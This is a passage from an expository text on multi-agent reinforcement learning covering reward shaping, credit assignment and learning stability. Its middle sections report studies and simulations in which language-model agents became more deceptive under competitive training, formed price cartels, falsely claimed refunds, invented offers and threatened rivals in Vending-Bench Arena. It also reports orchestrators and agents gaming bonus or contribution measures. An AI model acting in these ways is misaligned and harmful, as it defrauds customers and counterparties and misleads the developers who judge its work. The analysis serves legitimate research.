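Potential-based shaping can't remove a bad equilibrium, because the theorem guarantees that it leaves a game's equilibria unchanged. The one-round prisoner's dilemma has only one state before it ends, so shaping adds the same number to a player's payoff in all four cells, and mutual defection remains the only equilibrium. Rewarding each agent partly for the other's payoff can produce cooperation because it changes the equilibria. A developer who wants different equilibria has to change the rewards in a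 way the theorem doesn't cover.

The theorem also doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents will learn. In the two-robot example, suppose rewards are individual and there is no discounting. Each robot goes to the place it estimates to be worth more, choosing at random if the estimates are equal, and then replaces its estimate for that place with what it just earned there. Both estimates start at 0. The robots end up lifting the crate only if both try it in the first round, which has a one-in-four chance of happening. Otherwise, at least one finds a parcel worth 3 and keeps returning to it, and the other eventually does the same.

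If the developer now gives the crate a potential of 2, a robot gains 2 on arriving there and loses it again on finishing the task. Both robots go to the crate in the first round, earn 4 each in total and stay with it. If the developer puts the potential on the parcels instead, both robots always settle on parcels and earn 3 each. Carrying parcels and lifting the crate are both equilibria in every version, but the shaping determines which one these robots reach. This fits a 2003 result by Eric Wiewiora, which Lu and colleagues cite, that for one common learning method, shaping has the same effect as choosing different starting estimates.

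A good potential for a single agent is the value of each state under the best policy. Lu and colleagues extend this advice to games, but computing those values requires a full model of the environment. When a game has several equilibria, a state can have a different value in each, so the developer must also choose which equilibrium to aim for.

### Training language models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when language models learn from success in competition. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on three tasks: writing sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each item, the model wrote two competing messages. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty readers with different personas, who each chose one of the two. El and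 Zou then trained the model to imitate the message most readers chose and the reasoning the model had written before it. In another version, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the readers' comments.

This amounts to a relative reward. One message in each pair wins, even if both are honest or both are misleading.

Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. El and Zou measured success by how often the trained model's messages beat the untrained model's. With text feedback, Llama won 55.9% of sales contests, 54.9% of election contests and 52.4% of social media contests. Qwen won 50.5%, 53.0% and 57.5%, respectively. GPT-4o checked every message for harmful content, and human evaluators validated its accuracy. The table shows the share of messages it flagged before and after training with text feedback.

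| | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sales: misrepresentation** | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| **Elections: populism** | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| **Elections: disinformation** | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| **Social media: unsafe encouragement** | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |
| **Social media: disinformation** | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

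Nine of the ten rates rose, although El and Zou had instructed the models to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone when the product description did not mention silicone. Only the rate of disinformation in Llama's social media posts fell, even as the posts became more successful.

The abstract of *Moloch's Bargain* makes the trade-off look neater than the detailed results do. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of Llama. The version with the 6.3% gain learned by imitation alone, and its deceptive marketing rose by only 5.7%. The abstract's election figures combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism.

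When two competing sellers both train their models on a relative reward, nearly all of the advantage from training disappears. Llama's sales pitches won 56.3% of contests against the untrained model after imitation training and 55.9% after text feedback. When these two trained versions competed with each other, the text-feedback version won 50.5%. Both also misrepresented their products slightly more often than the untrained model did.

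It is less clear that competition itself caused the harm. After imitation training, Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 57%, from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 15. This was the largest relative increase in the sales task, yet Qwen's win rate rose by only 0.08 percentage points. El and Zou compare trained models mainly with untrained ones, so some of the change could come from training a model on its own sales pitches, regardless of which ones readers preferred. Training another copy on randomly chosen pitches would help separate the two effects.

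The success carries over to people, at least in sales. Human participants preferred pitches from Llama trained with text feedback to those from the untrained model in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the simulated result. But each model competed with its own output in a single pass through the data. The experiment therefore measures how a competitive reward affects one learner, and does not show whether two rivals that kept training against each other would grow steadily more deceptive.

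### The training that Anthropic removed

Vending-Bench 2, a simulation built by the testing company Andon Labs, involves much larger models. A model starts with $500, runs a vending machine business for a simulated year and is scored on its final bank balance. In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and, according to TechFeed, can email, trade with and pay one another. A page of notes titled *Andon Labs* quotes the prompt for Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, under which less profitable agents face shutdown. The Arena thus gives the agents a partly relative goal, but through instructions rather than training rewards, because it only tests models that are already trained.

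In the Arena simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 organized a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, according to Futurism. Andon Labs also found that in these simulations Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview falsely claimed to have paid refunds and used control over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

The link to training mentioned earlier comes from Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8, published on 28 May 2026. Anthropic found that Opus 4.7's training in business skills and in robustness against adversarial agents had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". Opus 4.8, which was trained without these components, did not show the same misconduct in Vending-Bench, but it was easier to scam and worse at negotiating.

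Opus 4.8 was much worse at business than Opus 4.7, finishing with $2,992 compared with $10,937 at the highest reasoning setting. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers, including over $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. Opus 4.7 also bargained suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted.

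Longer reasoning probably also caused some of that loss. At the "Max" reasoning setting, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7. Andon Labs suspects that this filled its working memory and forced it to condense its records more often, so it forgot more. At the "High" setting, Opus 4.8 finished with $5,787 and Opus 4.7 with $7,971, a much smaller gap.

Resistance to attack also changed, but not consistently. In one set of tests, an attacker hid instructions in material that the model read while operating a computer. With reasoning switched on and no extra safeguards, single attempts succeeded 7.1% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.5% against Opus 4.7. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, thinks the removed training probably caused such declines. But in browser tests, Opus 4.8 did better, with 31.5% of attempts succeeding against it and 40.0% against Opus 4.7. Professional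 testers had designed those attacks against Opus 4.7, which puts that model at a disadvantage.

### Cartels before and after

Anthropic's system card reports no clear instances of the earlier misconduct. Andon Labs, which ran the tests, found that Opus 4.8 no longer showed the earlier deception and power-seeking but still joined price cartels, though less often than earlier models. The accounts may differ partly because the system card discusses Vending-Bench 2, where the model has no rival agents to collude with, while Andon Labs also covers the Arena.

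In one run, Opus 4.8 accepted a price agreement and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. It also threatened sellers that left such agreements. In one message, it warned that it and an ally had "far deeper reserves" than a third seller, and that the third seller would run out of money first in a price war. This resembles the alliance of A and B against C above, where cooperating benefits A and B even under a relative reward.

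When Opus 4.8 turned down collusion, its written reasoning usually mentioned possible punishment rather than ethics. It often wrote that it was in a simulation, and it once skipped a price agreement because it was "probably against the rules". An earlier model, Sonnet 4.5, had cited integrity when it refused. So a drop in cartels doesn't necessarily mean that Opus 4.8 had become more considerate towards customers.

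Later models again showed more of the old behaviour. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (9 June 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a competing offer and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock. In five Arena runs, Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never did and still finished ahead of Fable 5. In separate business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in ten even if the two models were equally likely to collude.

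Opus 5 followed in July. Its *System Card* (2026) calls it Anthropic's most aligned model so far on an automated behavioural audit. In the Arena, however, it proposed or joined price agreements and invented competing offers when bargaining with suppliers, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for OpenAI's model and one for Moonshot's Kimi K3. Its average balance in the single-player version was $11,182, slightly above the Opus 4.7 figure, according to TechFeed.

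One episode in the July Arena closely matched the theory of relative rewards. According to TechCrunch, as quoted in Reece (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its two rivals to sell drinks for at least $2.15 and then charged $2.14 itself. All three were paying $1.50 a bottle, so if they had all kept the agreement, each would have earned 65 cents a bottle on about a third of the sales. If the cheapest seller attracts every customer, undercutting earns 64 cents a bottle on all the sales, nearly three times as much. An agent rewarded for its own profit also has a reason to undercut, unless it expects retaliation. But an agent rewarded only for its lead over the others gains nothing from an agreement that everyone keeps, so it benefits from proposing one only if it then breaks it.

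### How strong the evidence for a cause is

The best evidence that the removed training contributed to misconduct is Anthropic's own statement, since Anthropic monitors how its training environments affect behaviour and can compare model versions that outsiders never see. Business skill and misconduct also both fell in Opus 4.8, after the training was removed, which is consistent with the statement. But the statement is brief and includes no figures, and Opus 4.8 may differ from Opus 4.7 in many other ways.

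Even if the removed training was responsible, the results don't show which part of it was. Training to make money might teach a model to deceive suppliers, and training to resist hostile agents might teach it to treat everyone as an opponent, but Anthropic removed both at once. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the reward depended on the model's own profit or on beating others, so the case is weak evidence about relative rewards in particular.

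Lower ability could also explain part of the improvement. A model that negotiates badly and contacts its rivals less has fewer opportunities to collude. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8. Email volume doesn't explain the whole difference, since Andon Labs found that Fable 5's rate of coordination emails was still more than double Opus 4.8's after adjusting for the total number of emails.

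The later results show that leaving this training out of one model did not stop its successors from forming cartels. Anthropic said in May that it was working on new training to restore business skills while keeping the model's behaviour ethical. If Fable 5 and Opus 5 received some of that training, their cartels would support the original explanation. If they didn't, something else is enough to produce cartels, perhaps general training on difficult tasks or a prompt that makes survival depend on profit. GPT-5.6 Sol also made a price agreement, and because a different developer trained it, this too suggests that something else can be enough.

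A direct test would be to train one copy of a model on the business tasks and compare it with a copy that did not get that training. Training more copies on the same tasks, one scored by profit, one by rank and one by the combined welfare of sellers and customers, would show whether the misconduct comes from business training in general or from whose results the developer rewards.

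## Dividing credit for joint work

A team reward gives every agent the same number, whether it did most of the work or none. *Credit assignment* means deciding how much each agent, or each action, contributed to a joint result, so that training can reinforce what helped.

### Why a shared reward teaches slowly

Suppose ten agents each succeed at their part of a job half the time, and the team reward is the number of successes. An agent's own success adds 1 to the reward, but the other nine agents' total number of successes varies with a standard deviation of 1.5, so an agent can learn little from a single attempt about whether its own action was good. With 100 agents, the standard deviation is about 5. Because averaging reduces noise only by the square root of the number of attempts, an agent in the larger team needs about eleven times as many attempts to learn the same thing.

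Dividing credit is harder when the reward arrives only at the end of a long task, because the learner has to work out both which agent helped and when. In *TAR2*, Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues (2025) train a network to split the final reward into a share for each agent at each step, with the shares adding up to the original reward.

If early success is rare, there may be no reward to split. In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, Urgun and Gungor (2026) trained pairs of simulated chefs in two kitchens in Overcooked, a cooking game in which delivering a correct soup earns 20 points. With that reward alone, the chefs scored 0 in both kitchens after 409,600 training steps. In a foraging game with short episodes, however, the task reward alone did about as well as a reward with hand-designed bonuses.

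A shared reward also permits *free-riding*, where an agent contributes little but receives the same reward as the rest. Under a pure team reward, an agent never gains by withholding useful work, because its own reward falls with the team's. Idleness becomes attractive when the work is demanding or another agent is already doing it. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes another way idleness can arise. Once one agent has a useful policy, a second agent's experiments may disturb it, so training can discourage the second agent from trying anything.

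### Three measures of contribution

The *difference reward*, which David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed around 2000, is the team's result minus the result it would have had without the agent:

Dᵢ = G(whole team) − G(team without agent i)

Suppose agent A searches sites 1 and 2, B searches sites 2 and 3, and C searches only site 3. The team earns one point for each distinct site, so its total is 3. Without A, nobody searches site 1 and the total drops to 2, so A's difference reward is 1. Removing either B or C alone still leaves all three sites covered, so B and C each have a difference reward of 0.

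The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley also introduced in 1953, averages an agent's contribution over every order in which the team could have assembled. In the order A, B, C, agent A adds two sites, B adds site 3 and C adds nothing. In the order C, B, A, each agent adds one site. Over all six possible orders, A adds a total of 9 sites, B adds 6 and C adds 3, so their Shapley values are 1.5, 1 and 0.5.

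| | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Difference reward** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Shapley value** | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 |

With difference rewards, B and C earn nothing for searching site 3 because each duplicates the other. If searching carries even a small penalty, both learn to stop, and if they stop at the same time, the total falls to 2. Either agent can then earn 1 by returning to site 3 alone. If there is a fourth site worth 1 point, C can raise its difference reward from 0 to 1 by moving there, and the team's total also rises by 1. As long as an agent's action doesn't affect what the others do, the subtracted term stays the same, so the agent's difference reward changes by the same amount as the team's result.

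Shapley-value rewards would train B and C to keep searching site 3, since both earn something for it. That is useful if the team needs a backup in case a searcher fails, but it can reward duplication. If the fourth site is worth only 0.4, C earns 0.5 by staying at site 3 and 0.4 by moving, even though moving would raise the team's total from 3 to 3.4.

Shapley values always add up to the team's result, while difference rewards can add up to less, as here, or to more. For example, if a soup worth 20 needs both a supplier and a cook, removing either one loses all 20, so each has a difference reward of 20 and a Shapley value of 10.

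The *counterfactual baseline* compares an agent's action with what that agent usually does, instead of with its absence. Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced it in 2018 in a method called COMA. Each action's score is

Q(all actions) − Σ π(a′) · Q(a′ and the others' actions)

where Q is the expected team result and π(a′) is the probability that the agent chooses action a′. Suppose C searches site 3 half the time and a fourth site worth 1 point the other half. The team then finds three or four sites, and the baseline is 3.5. Searching site 3 scores −0.5 and searching site 4 scores +0.5, so C learns to move. COMA estimates these results with a second network, so it doesn't need to replay the task for every alternative.

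The measures also differ in how much computation they require. A difference reward needs one extra result per agent, but an exact Shapley value needs the result of every subset of the team. That is 8 subsets for three agents and more than 10³⁰ for 100. Kapoor and colleagues note that exact computation is intractable in large systems, and that approximations can miss subtle interactions between agents.

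### A supplier without a share

Dividing credit wrongly can be worse than sharing it equally. In one of the Overcooked kitchens, a counter separates the two chefs, and only one can supply ingredients. Urgun and Gungor added bonuses of 3 points for putting an ingredient in the pot, 3 for usefully picking up a dish and 5 for picking up a cooked soup. The chefs scored 65.6 on average when they split these bonuses equally, but only 0.4 when each bonus went entirely to the chef who performed the action.

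The same thing happened with a better reward that a language model had helped to write. Giving the whole placement bonus to the chef who placed an ingredient again reduced the score to 0.4, and useful placements fell from 13.8 to 2.1 per episode. The total bonus for any given play stayed the same, but the supplier no longer received a share and stopped supplying. Both difference rewards and Shapley values would have credited the supplier, because the chefs cannot make soup without ingredients.

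Another flaw in the original bonuses was that picking up a cooked soup earned 5 points even if it was the wrong soup. In 150 test episodes with acting-chef credit, the chefs delivered 407 soups. All of them were invalid, and 386 contained one onion instead of three.

### Kimi K2.5's reward

Moonshot faced a similar problem with bonuses when it trained the orchestrator of Kimi K2.5, the agent that assigns work to the others. The technical report, *Kimi K2.5*, gives this reward:

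r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

Here r_perf scores the result of the whole task, r_parallel rewards starting subagents, and r_finish rewards the share of subtasks they complete. The last two are bonuses, weighted by λ₁ and λ₂.

With r_perf alone, the orchestrator may learn to do everything itself, which Moonshot calls *serial collapse*. A plausible reason is that an inexperienced orchestrator delegates badly, so working alone earns more reward at first, and training reinforces it. The bonus for starting subagents encourages the orchestrator to keep delegating, but it can also lead to *spurious parallelism*, in which the orchestrator starts many subagents without meaningfully dividing the task. The bonus for finished subtasks is meant to prevent this, but the orchestrator can still collect it by assigning trivial subtasks that are sure to be finished.

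Suppose an orchestrator solves 60% of tasks alone and 40% when it pads the work with trivial subtasks, and that padding earns both bonuses in full, each with weight λ. The average reward is then 0.4 + 2λ with padding and 0.6 without it, so padding gets more reward whenever λ is above 0.1. The bonuses don't have the potential-based form described earlier, so they can change which policy is best. Moonshot therefore lowers both weights to zero over the course of training, so that by the end the reward depends only on the task result.

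Moonshot also limits the orchestrator's *critical steps*, which are its own steps plus those of the longest-running subagent at each stage. If the orchestrator takes one step and three subagents take 10, 12 and 40, the stage counts as 41 steps instead of 63. Splitting the longest job into two jobs of 20 steps reduces this to 21. Adding a useless 5-step subagent doesn't change the count. Moonshot's announcement of *Kimi K2.5* points out that extra subtasks help only if they shorten the longest path. But subtasks that don't lengthen the path aren't penalized, so a trained orchestrator could still waste computing power on subagents that don't harm the answer.

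The subagents stay frozen throughout, partly because whether the final answer is correct doesn't show how well each subagent worked. Moonshot kept this arrangement for the next version, according to Kimi's *K2.6 Agent Swarm [Beta]*. Kimi's *Agent Swarm*, a help page for the later K3 version, still names the same training method.

On broad web searches, the swarm raised K2.5's score from 72.8% to 79.0% and was up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. These results compare whole systems, so they don't show how much either bonus contributed.

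*ThreadWeaver* (2025) looked for the same kind of gaming in a model that learned to split its reasoning into parallel branches and received a bonus for speed. The paper found no clear evidence that the model created redundant branches to inflate the bonus. This result may not hold for larger bonuses, because the bonus was small and capped, each attempt was limited to 40,000 tokens, and the model had first learned from good examples.

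### Idle agents in language-model teams

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, measured free-riding between two agents running on the same model. A planning agent and a reasoning agent took turns working on a maths problem, and every turn received the same credit for the final answer. To measure how much a message mattered, the researchers blocked the model's attention to it and recorded how much the model's predictions for the next message changed. During training, the reasoning agent's influence fell towards zero while the planner's grew. The reasoning agent often left its turn blank or just summarized what the planner had written.

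With a 7-billion-parameter model, this team averaged 51.97% on seven maths benchmarks, while a single agent trained in the usual way averaged 55.08%, so adding the second agent made the system worse. After Zhang and colleagues changed the training, the team reached 58.43%. The ranking was the same with a model twice the size, where the original team scored 57.24%, the single agent 58.05% and the improved team 62.49%.

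The shared reward only partly caused the idleness. The original method also divided each conversation's update by its number of turns, so each turn in a two-turn success counted three times as much as each turn in a six-turn success. Early in training, conversations with an idle agent tended to be shorter, so the division favoured idleness when they succeeded. For failed conversations, the formula used by Zhang and colleagues discourages a short failure more strongly than a long one, which should work against idleness, although they argue that failures create the same bias as successes.

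Their new method removes this division and rewards messages for influencing the next message. It averages the influence of similar messages across many attempts, as a substitute for Shapley values that takes less compute. It also rewards the reasoning agent for discarding its earlier work when that helps. The full method scored 52.34% on OlympiadBench, a set of hard maths problems. Restoring the division reduced the score to 47.85%, and removing the credit for influence reduced it to 45.31%. Influence is an imperfect measure of contribution because a persuasive mistake can be very influential, so the method also keeps the reward for correct answers.

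A shared reward doesn't always produce idle agents. In *s3*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) gave each of four small language models a private number. The team succeeded if any agent submitted all four numbers in order. Teams trained with a shared reward succeeded 93% of the time. Early in training, about half of the teams had an agent that never sent its number. By the end, in about 80% of teams, each agent broadcast its number exactly once.

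In this task, the team fails if any number is missing, so no agent can cover for another. When the rest of the team does its part, each agent's difference reward equals the whole team reward, and sharing that reward already gives every agent the right incentive. Jha and colleagues therefore didn't need to credit agents separately. They compared eight separate teams' attempts at the same problem and reinforced what the better teams did. The method struggled with 16 agents, and each version was trained only once.

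### Credit for a single message

Zhang's survey sorts rewards for language-model teams into eight families. Rewards can be shared or individual, or they can be given for a particular role, intermediate steps, passing a verifier's checks, debate or orchestration, such as K2.5's bonus for parallel work. The eighth family, hybrids, was the most common, with 15 of the survey's 84 works, followed by shared rewards with 10. Credit usually goes to a whole agent (23 works) or a role (10), and only 2 works assign it to individual messages. Zhang chose the 84 works by hand, and many are benchmarks or background works that assign no credit, so these counts don't show how common each approach is in the field.

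*The Trace Is the State* (2026), one of the two message-level works, introduces a method called C3. If agents respond only to what is in a shared log, a developer can return to any point in the log, replace one message and run the rest again. The difference in the team's result measures that message's effect directly, so the developer doesn't need to train a network to predict it. Training with C3 produced a better team and used fewer training tokens. The method doesn't apply directly when something outside the log matters, such as a website that an agent has changed.

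*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies a difference reward to a pair of agents, one that thinks about a maths problem and one that solves it. The reward compares the pair's result with the result when one agent is removed. In a second method, agents evaluate themselves and each other, while a check of the final answer keeps most of the weight. Both methods often improved the pair's reasoning, but the gains varied between models and datasets.

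In *From Delegation to Coordination*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an orchestrator and its subagents together, which Moonshot chose not to do. Each subagent returns a single report, which a separate model labels helpful, neutral or harmful. That model sees the correct answer and the subagent's search results, but not the team's final answer. The label limits how much of the team's credit the subagent receives.

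Suppose one of four attempts at a question succeeds. Under the group scoring described earlier, it scores about +1.73 and each failed attempt about −0.58. A harmful report in the successful attempt gets 0 instead of +1.73, and a helpful report in a failed attempt gets 0 instead of −0.58. All other reports keep the team's score. (The method then scales these numbers so that attempts with many subagents don't dominate.)

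The table shows results on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches. The three trained versions all started from the model in the first row.

| | Correct answers | Helpful reports | Harmful reports | Critical steps per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before reinforcement learning** | 72.50% | 27.11% | 12.89% | 403 |
| **Only the orchestrator learns** | 70.39% | 27.42% | 11.21% | 422 |
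| **All learn, shared credit** | 71.00% | 21.15% | 13.84% | 323 |
| **All learn, credit by report** | 73.49% | 31.52% | 9.87% | 244 |

Shared credit made helpful reports rarer than before training, as one would expect if subagents were getting credit for other agents' work. Crediting reports separately gave a modest advantage in accuracy. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, so 2.49 percentage points is about 32 questions, and the gain over the untrained starting point is about 13 questions. The 24.5% drop in critical steps compared with shared credit is more striking, especially because the reward didn't include speed. Training only the orchestrator, as Moonshot does, reduced accuracy here, but Wu and colleagues used a different model and none of Moonshot's bonuses.

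### Claiming and hiding contributions

When an agent's reward depends on its measured contribution, the agent can earn more by changing the measurement. In the search example, B could tell C to leave site 3 alone. The team still finds three sites, but B is now the only agent at site 3. If the developer removes B's search but assumes that C would still have stayed away, the team finds only two sites, and B's difference reward rises from 0 to 1. B's message lowered the score that the developer subtracts, without helping the team. Replaying the task without B or its message prevents this, because C then searches site 3 and B's difference reward returns to 0.

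By the same reasoning, agents might keep useful knowledge to themselves. An agent that explains its method to the others becomes easier to replace, which lowers its difference reward.

So far the evidence for this is indirect. The closest experiment is a second version of the number task, in which Jha and colleagues rewarded each agent only when it submitted a correct list itself. Success fell to 13%. More and more agents read their teammates' numbers before sending their own, and many eventually sent nothing. But this was an individual reward, which gives an agent nothing for helping a teammate. A difference reward would have rewarded agents for sending their numbers, so in this task it should have kept them sending their numbers. In a maze-like search where any agent could find the exit alone, individual rewards did about as well as shared ones.

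Exaggeration is a more obvious risk when a model judges contributions by reading the agents' own reports. To reduce this risk, Wu and colleagues' judge treats a correct guess without evidence as neutral, and any label given with less than 80% confidence is changed to neutral. The reward for fooling the judge is also limited, because a "helpful" label only cancels a penalty when the team fails and adds nothing when it succeeds. Harmful reports, which include confident but misleading claims, were less common than under shared credit. However, the same judging rules produced both the training labels and these figures, so an exaggerated report that fooled the judge would have counted as helpful in both.

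## Whether joint learning settles

Rewards and credit rules determine which way training pushes each agent. They don't determine whether the agents ever stop moving, because every update to one agent changes what the others learn from. *Stability* is the general word for whether joint learning settles, and it can mean at least four things:

- The policies converge, changing less and less as training goes on.
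- Only their average converges. The policies keep moving, but the average of all the policies so far approaches a fixed point.
- The resting point survives small disturbances, so training brings the agents back after a nudge.
- The resting point survives the arrival of a new agent, which gives the original agents no reason to change their policies.

In rock-paper-scissors, the agents' average play can converge while their policies do not. If one agent plays mostly rock, its opponent learns to play paper, and the first agent then learns to play scissors. As this cycle repeats, each move can average one third of play, which is the equilibrium, although both agents are predictable at any given moment. A developer releases one version of an agent rather than the average of all versions. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) therefore treats convergence of the policies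 themselves as more desirable, but notes that classical results mostly concern averages.

A small disturbance can also push agents away from a resting point. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each agent's reward puts a weight of 0.3 on the other's payoff. Two agents that start exactly at its randomized equilibrium, each cooperating half the time, stay there. But if A's probability of cooperating rises to 0.51 and B's falls to 0.49, A earns more by cooperating and B earns more by defecting. Training then widens the gap until A always cooperates and B always defects, an outcome that is stable under small disturbances.

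The two self-driving cars that both take the motorway are in a more stable arrangement, since each gets 3 there and would get only 2 on the beachfront. If a third car joins them and the extra congestion cuts the motorway's value to 1 for each car, one of them would do better by switching to the beachfront. An arrangement that survives small disturbances can therefore break up when a new agent arrives.

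### A game that spirals outwards

Suppose one player chooses a number x and wants the product xy to be low, while the other chooses y and wants it to be high. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0, where neither player can change the product alone. Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, use this game to explain why an image generator and the fake-detector it trains against tend to oscillate. If both players follow their gradients at the same time, with step size η, the updates are

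x ← x − ηy  and  y ← y + ηx

The squared distance from the equilibrium after one step is

(x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

With η = 0.1, the squared distance grows by 1% a step, so the distance grows by about 0.5% a step. Over 1,000 steps, the distance grows by a factor of about 145.

The players spiral away from the equilibrium because they move in discrete steps. On a graph of x and y with the equilibrium at the centre, each step is at right angles to the line from the centre to the current point. If the players moved continuously, they would circle the equilibrium at a constant distance. Each discrete step instead follows a straight line tangent to the circle, so it ends outside the circle and the next step starts further out. Each lap takes about 63 steps and ends about 37% further from the equilibrium than it began.

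Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't stop it. With η = 0.01, the same amount of training takes 10,000 steps, and the distance grows by a factor of 1.65. Both players use exact gradients, so noise does not cause this growth.

Other update rules behave very differently. The table shows how far the players are from the equilibrium after 1,000 steps of size 0.1, starting from x = 1 and y = 0.

| Update rule | Distance of the last position | Distance of the average position |
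|---|---|---|
| **Simultaneous** | 145 | 1.4 |
| **Alternating** | 0.98 | 0.005 |
| **Lookahead** | 0.007 | 0.01 |
| **Optimistic** | 0.006 | 0.01 |

With *alternating* updates, the first player moves and the second responds to the new x instead of the old one. Each move slides points parallel to one axis, which changes the shape of a patch of starting points but not its area. Simultaneous updates spiral outward and enlarge the patch by 1% each step. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) states that alternating updates preserve area. Under alternating updates, the players' positions stay bounded but keep going round a slightly squashed circle, so their policies never converge, although the average of those policies over time does.

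*Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) proves that when players take turns updating in zero-sum games like the xy game, their strategies cycle within a bounded region. Each player's *regret*, how much more it would have earned from the best fixed choice, also stays bounded. *J-Zero* also trains its three models one at a time, but the xy game shows that taking turns doesn't guarantee that the models settle.

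With *lookahead* updates, both players work out where an ordinary step would take them, then step from their original position using the gradients at the predicted point. This turns the step slightly inwards. Each update multiplies the squared distance by 1 − η² + η⁴, or 0.9901, so the players spiral in about as fast as simultaneous players spiral out.

An *optimistic* update gets a similar effect without the extra calculation. It uses twice the current gradient minus the previous one, which amounts to guessing that the gradient will change again as it just did:

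x ← x − 2ηy + ηy(previous)

The other player does the same with the signs reversed. *Training GANs with Optimism* (2017) proved that the last position, not only the average, ends up close to an equilibrium in such games. *Optimistic Gradient Descent Ascent in Zero-Sum and General-Sum Bilinear Games* (De Montbrun and Renault, 2022) later proved exponentially fast convergence for any payoff matrix, given a suitable step size. These rules correct for changes in the gradients, whereas opponent shaping, the subject of the next section, is meant to steer the other agent's learning.

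### Games in which all agents climb one hill

In a *potential game*, there is a single function Φ of all the agents' policies such that whenever one agent changes its policy and the others keep theirs, its expected reward changes by exactly as much as Φ. (The potential in reward shaping is instead a function of the state.) An agent that improves its own reward therefore raises Φ, and since Φ has a maximum, the agents can't keep improving one after another forever. In a common-interest game, the shared reward is a potential.

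The xy game has no such function. From x = 1, y = 1, the first player gains 2 by moving to x = −1, and the second then gains 2 by moving to y = −1. The first then gains 2 by returning to x = 1, and the second gains 2 by returning to y = 1. These four moves would raise Φ by 8, but they end at the starting point, where Φ must have its original value.

Even in a potential game, learning can fail to settle if the agents update in the wrong way. Suppose two agents each earn 1 if they choose the same side and 0 otherwise. If one starts on the left and the other on the right, and both always switch to their best response at the same time, they swap sides forever. Taking turns or moving in small steps prevents this.

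*Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to tasks with many states. It proved that if every agent independently follows the gradient of its own reward, the group comes within ε of a Nash equilibrium after a number of updates proportional to 1/ε². If the agents must estimate their gradients from samples, the bound is proportional to 1/ε⁶, so halving the permitted error multiplies the bound by 64. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (2021) proved that the policies themselves converge under a related method if the steps are small enough.

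A developer can't confirm that a task has a potential function by checking the rewards in each state separately. Leonardos and colleagues constructed tasks in which every state is a potential game but the whole task is not, because the agents' actions also affect which state comes next.

### Cycles, chaos and impossibility

Mixed-motive games in general have no potential function, and neither do most zero-sum games. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies zero-sum games between agents whose learning rule favours actions with good past results but penalises extreme policies. It proves that almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, even if the two agents use different penalties. The result extends to networks of agents playing zero-sum games with their neighbours.

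Learning can also be chaotic, meaning that tiny differences between starting policies grow until the paths have little in common. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) reviews several proofs of chaos, including a 2021 result by Andrade and colleagues that a standard learning rule can follow arbitrarily complex paths with only two agents. The average can converge even when the policies are chaotic, so a smooth average score is poor evidence that the agents have settled.

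Milionis and colleagues also proved that no deterministic rule whose next step depends only on the current policies fixes this for every game. In one variant of rock-paper-scissors, every such rule has starting points from which the agents don't converge to an equilibrium in the required sense. For a family of similar games, the agents can't even reliably get within about 0.09 of an equilibrium, with payoffs scaled from 0 to 1.

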